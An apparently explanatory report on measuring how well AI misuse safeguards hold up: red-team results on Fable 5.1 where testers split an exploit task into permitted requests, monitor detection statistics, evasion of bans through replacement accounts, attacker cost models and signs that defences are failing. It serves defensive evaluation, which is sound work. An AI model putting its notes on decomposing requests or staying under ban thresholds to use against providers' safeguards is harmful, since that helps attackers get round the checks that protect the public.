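A provider should define what counts as a successful attack before the test, because testers and providers often disagree about it afterwards. Soon after Claude Fable 5 launched, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it, and Anthropic replied that it wasn't a real jailbreak (SecurityWeek, *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*).

Trajectory Labs, a company Anthropic hired to attack Fable 5.1, reported 11 possible breaks in tasks that required an exploit for a known software flaw. Anthropic judged one to be permitted defensive work. In the other ten, the testers had divided the task into requests that Anthropic's policy allows. Six of those ten produced no working exploit, and four produced one only with the help of a less capable model. Anthropic expects that less capable models could do about as well without Fable 5.1. A control test could check this by giving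 the same testers only the less capable model.

Anthropic's draft severity scale for jailbreaks measures what an attacker gains over tools that are already available. Its example is a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. In December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, the jailbreak would have counted as serious. Today it would score zero, because every scanner detects Log4Shell. A definition of success therefore needs regular updates as other models improve.

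When testers try to extract information from a model, someone has to grade the answers they get. Clymer and colleagues compare each answer with what the model would have given without safeguards. Penalising testers for submitting wrong answers is the most realistic method, since a novice who acts on a wrong answer loses time. Their example instead lets testers resubmit every few minutes until the answer is good enough, which makes attacks look somewhat easier than they are.

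### When being caught ends the attempt

Greenblatt proposed a test for his biology service in which being caught is final. A red team of biologists and language-model specialists tries to get answers to a moderate number of varied bioterrorism queries, say 50, and the service passes if the team can't do this without a very high chance of being caught. The testers know the general design of the safeguards but not necessarily the unpublished details, and several different teams should try.

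If the monitors have a 5% chance of catching each forbidden query, independent of the others, they will catch a team within 50 such queries 92% of the time. To reach 99%, they would have to catch about 9% of forbidden queries.

Testing with a few teams can't establish that the chance of being caught is very high. If ten teams try and all are caught, the provider can be 95% confident only that the chance is at least 74%. To show with the same confidence that the chance is at least 95%, the provider would need 59 teams, all caught, and to show that it is at least 99%, it would need 299. A provider could instead estimate the detection rate per query from fewer teams, but it would have to assume that queries are independent, which may not be true, as explained earlier.

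Treating the first ban as final makes sense when customers have to prove their identity and can't easily get a second account. For ordinary accounts, it overstates the strength of the defence. In the earlier example with $5 accounts, an attacker had a 2.4% chance of succeeding before the first ban but a 64% chance across 41 accounts. Whether a provider passes its own test can therefore depend on whether the test stops at the first ban.

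### From red-team hours to a risk estimate

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, distinguishes cases based on what a model can't do from cases based on measures that control its use. Clymer and colleagues work through an example for a model that could do serious harm without safeguards:

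1. The developer sets a threshold for the expected harm per year that it will allow the model to add. The threshold has no fixed value. Each developer has to turn its own categories of risk, such as "high", into numbers.
2. Experts write a set of requests that represents what a novice would need to ask.
3. Each member of the red team tries to get answers, which shows how many they get for the time spent.
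4. The developer adds the time that bans would cost.
5. The developer patches jailbreaks during the test, after every 24 hours or every three answers, whichever comes first. In the example, a novice can't use more than three answers a day. If jailbreaks are rare, the developer can give variations of one to several testers and see how well patching works against each.
6. Experts estimate how many novices try each year, how long they persist, how likely they are to succeed and how much harm they would do.

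Let *N* be the number of attempts per year, *D* the harm from a successful one, *f(t)* the distribution of the time people are willing to spend, and *P(t)* the chance of success after time *t*. The expected harm per year is

*R = N·D·∫P(t)·f(t) dt*

Safeguards change *P(t)*. If someone with an unguarded model needs 20 days to reach a certain chance of success, and evading the safeguards takes another 200 days, they need 220 days to reach it. The developer calculates *R* both with the guarded model and without any model, and the difference must stay below the threshold.

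In a hypothetical example, ten people a year attempt an attack that would cause $1 billion of damage, and half of those still trying give up every 60 days. The attack requires research that depends on 100 answers from the model, and anyone who completes it has a 5% chance of success. Getting those answers takes 20 days with an unguarded model, and the safeguards add two days per answer.

| Invented case | Days needed | Share who persist | Expected damage per year |
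|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 300 | 3.1% | $16 million |
| Unguarded model | 20 | 79% | $397 million |
| Guarded model | 220 | 7.9% | $39 million |

The guarded model adds about $24 million a year, so it would pass a $50 million threshold. If a new jailbreak cut the delay to half a day per answer, attackers would need only 70 days and the model would add about $207 million.

The developer therefore keeps testing after release, and commits to improving the safeguards or restricting access within a month if it expects the risk to exceed the threshold. To check whether a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak. With their example numbers, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, because novices need time to use the model's answers. They acknowledge that a month would be too slow for attacks that take only days.

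They also call the calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. It assumes that safeguards work only by taking up attackers' time, and that the number of attempts each year is fixed. A threat of prison that deters someone from trying would therefore not lower the estimate.

Comparing the model with no model at all also raises the problem of displacement. If an open-weight model let people finish the research in 200 days, the guarded model in the example would add no risk, but the victims would be worse off than if neither model existed. A developer could pass the test more easily because someone else had released a dangerous model.

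### Official guidance and recent results

UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps. The developer states what its safeguards must prevent and which attackers it has in mind, describes the safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, plans regular reassessments, and decides whether all this is enough. AISI wants third parties to gather or assess some of the evidence. It also sees value in publishing the developer's reasoning, with sensitive details removed if necessary.

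Clymer and colleagues, several of whom work at AISI, follow the same five steps but add a numerical threshold. AISI's guidance is easier to apply because it doesn't require an estimate of how many would-be terrorists there are. But without a threshold, two developers could reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence. FAR.AI has proposed a simpler minimum standard. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, it consists entirely of defences that other developers already use. An outsider could check fairly easily whether a developer meets it, but today's common defences may not be good enough.

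The time experts need to find a universal jailbreak has become a common measure of safeguard strength. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* details the rise from ten minutes to seven hours that Davies described. An expert tested the biological misuse safeguards of two leading systems. A publicly known attack worked on the first, while the second required a new jailbreak. The comparison covers only two systems, in one of the best-defended fields.

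AISI also found that more capable models were not much harder to break. In data from a public competition, capability explained only about a tenth of the variation in robustness. AISI thinks the effort developers put into safeguards matters most.

Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours testing Fable 5.1 in 2026, sent over 6,500 requests and found no universal jailbreak. 10a Labs ran over 6,700 prompts and got nothing that an attacker could use as a weapon. These tests concerned cyber misuse, so they can't show how much biological safeguards have improved since AISI's tests.

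If a team finds universal jailbreaks at a steady average rate, 74 hours of searching without finding one is good evidence (at the 95% level) that the average search takes at least 25 hours. The true average could be 30 hours or 3,000. To show with the same confidence that the average is at least 100 hours, the team would have to search for about 300 hours without success.

### Three invented attackers

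The cost-per-success formula can show which safeguard to improve first. The numbers below are invented. The hobbyist's 50 cents per attempt is mostly the value of their time. The criminal's expected penalty assumes that one ban in 1,000 leads to a prosecution the criminal would pay $50,000 to avoid.

| | Hobbyist | Criminal | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per attempt (*c*) | $0.50 | $0.05 | $0.05 |
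| Chance of success per attempt (*p*) | 0.5% | 1% | 2% |
| Chance of a ban per attempt (*d*) | 2% | 10% | 1% |
| Price of an account (*a*) | $1 | $5 | $200 |
| Expected penalty per ban (*sS*) | $0 | $50 | $0 |
| Value of a success | $180 | $1,500 | $1 million |

The state pays more per account because it builds convincing false identities, which also helps it avoid bans. Suppose the provider could spend the same amount to halve *p*, triple *d* or make accounts ten times as expensive.

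| Cost per success | Hobbyist | Criminal | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | $105 | $560 | $303 |
| Half the chance of success | **$209** | $1,115 | $405 |
| Three times the chance of a ban | $113 | **$1,660** | $503 |
| Accounts ten times as expensive | $150 | $1,055 | **$3,003** |
| All three changes | $450 | $6,060 | $8,005 |

Halving the chance of success raises the hobbyist's cost the most, because their main expense is the attempts. It is also the only single change that raises their cost above the $180 a success is worth to them. More frequent bans raise the criminal's cost the most, because each ban carries a risk of prosecution. Without that risk, the criminal's cost would start at $60, and raising the price of accounts would have the largest effect, increasing the cost to $555. Tripling the ban rate would increase it to $160.

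Account prices affect the state's costs most, but even all three changes together leave those costs below 1% of what a success is worth. The provider would need something other than cost to stop the state, such as restricting the capability to customers it has vetted.

These results depend on how much the provider can change each number. Halving *p* always raises the cost by more than doubling *d* does, because it makes the attacker pay for more queries as well as more bans. Tripling *d* raises the criminal's cost by more than halving *p* only because it is a larger change.

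A test on exempt accounts would have measured only the cost of attempts, which is $100 for the hobbyist, $5 for the criminal and $2.50 for the state. Attempts make up 95% of the hobbyist's total cost but less than 1% of the criminal's and the state's. The test would have made the model look hardest to break for the hobbyist, who is the least dangerous of the three.

### Signs that a defence is failing

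A provider also needs to notice when its estimates go out of date. Most warning signs can also have an innocent explanation, so they are reasons to investigate or repeat a test.

| Sign | What may have gone wrong | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Resellers charge less for accounts | Sign-up checks have become easier to pass | Customers want fewer accounts |
| Jailbreaks get cheaper on black markets | They have become easier to find | Sellers are offering fakes |
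| Flags cluster just below the level that triggers a ban | Attackers have worked out the threshold | A group of honest customers works on a sensitive topic |
| Flags suddenly drop | Attackers have a jailbreak that the classifier misses | Attackers have given up or moved elsewhere |
| Banned users return sooner | Accounts have become easier to replace | The provider has got better at recognising them |
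| Fixes last only days | Attackers can easily vary the same idea | More people are reporting new versions |
| Outsiders find jailbreaks that the red team missed | The red team is too small or too similar in its methods | The outsiders got lucky |

Jailbreak prices are useful because they reflect attackers' experience with the whole defence, including the parts that a red team can't legally test. In the example by Clymer and colleagues, the developer watches black markets and buys jailbreaks that a novice could afford. The developer can then patch them, but buying them also pays people to find more.

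A provider can use the lifetime of a fix to estimate how much of the time its model is exposed. If each fix holds for six days and the provider then needs two days to find and block the next version of the jailbreak, attackers have a working version a quarter of the time.

A fix's success against the original attack is less informative. When Fable 5 returned in July, its new classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*). An attacker who kept using it would need more than 100 attempts on average to get past the classifier, and would lose more than 20 accounts at a 20% ban rate. The figure doesn't cover new versions of the technique, which a red team would have to test separately.

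A provider may also miss jailbreaks because outsiders often have no way to report them, as AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* argues. A lack of reports is reassuring only if people know where to send them and don't expect to be banned for reporting.

Restricting access to a popular model is expensive, so a developer that hasn't decided before a crisis when to do it will be tempted to hold off until there is more evidence. Clymer and colleagues recommend rehearsing the response before release, so that the developer knows whether it can fix or restrict a model within its own one-month deadline.
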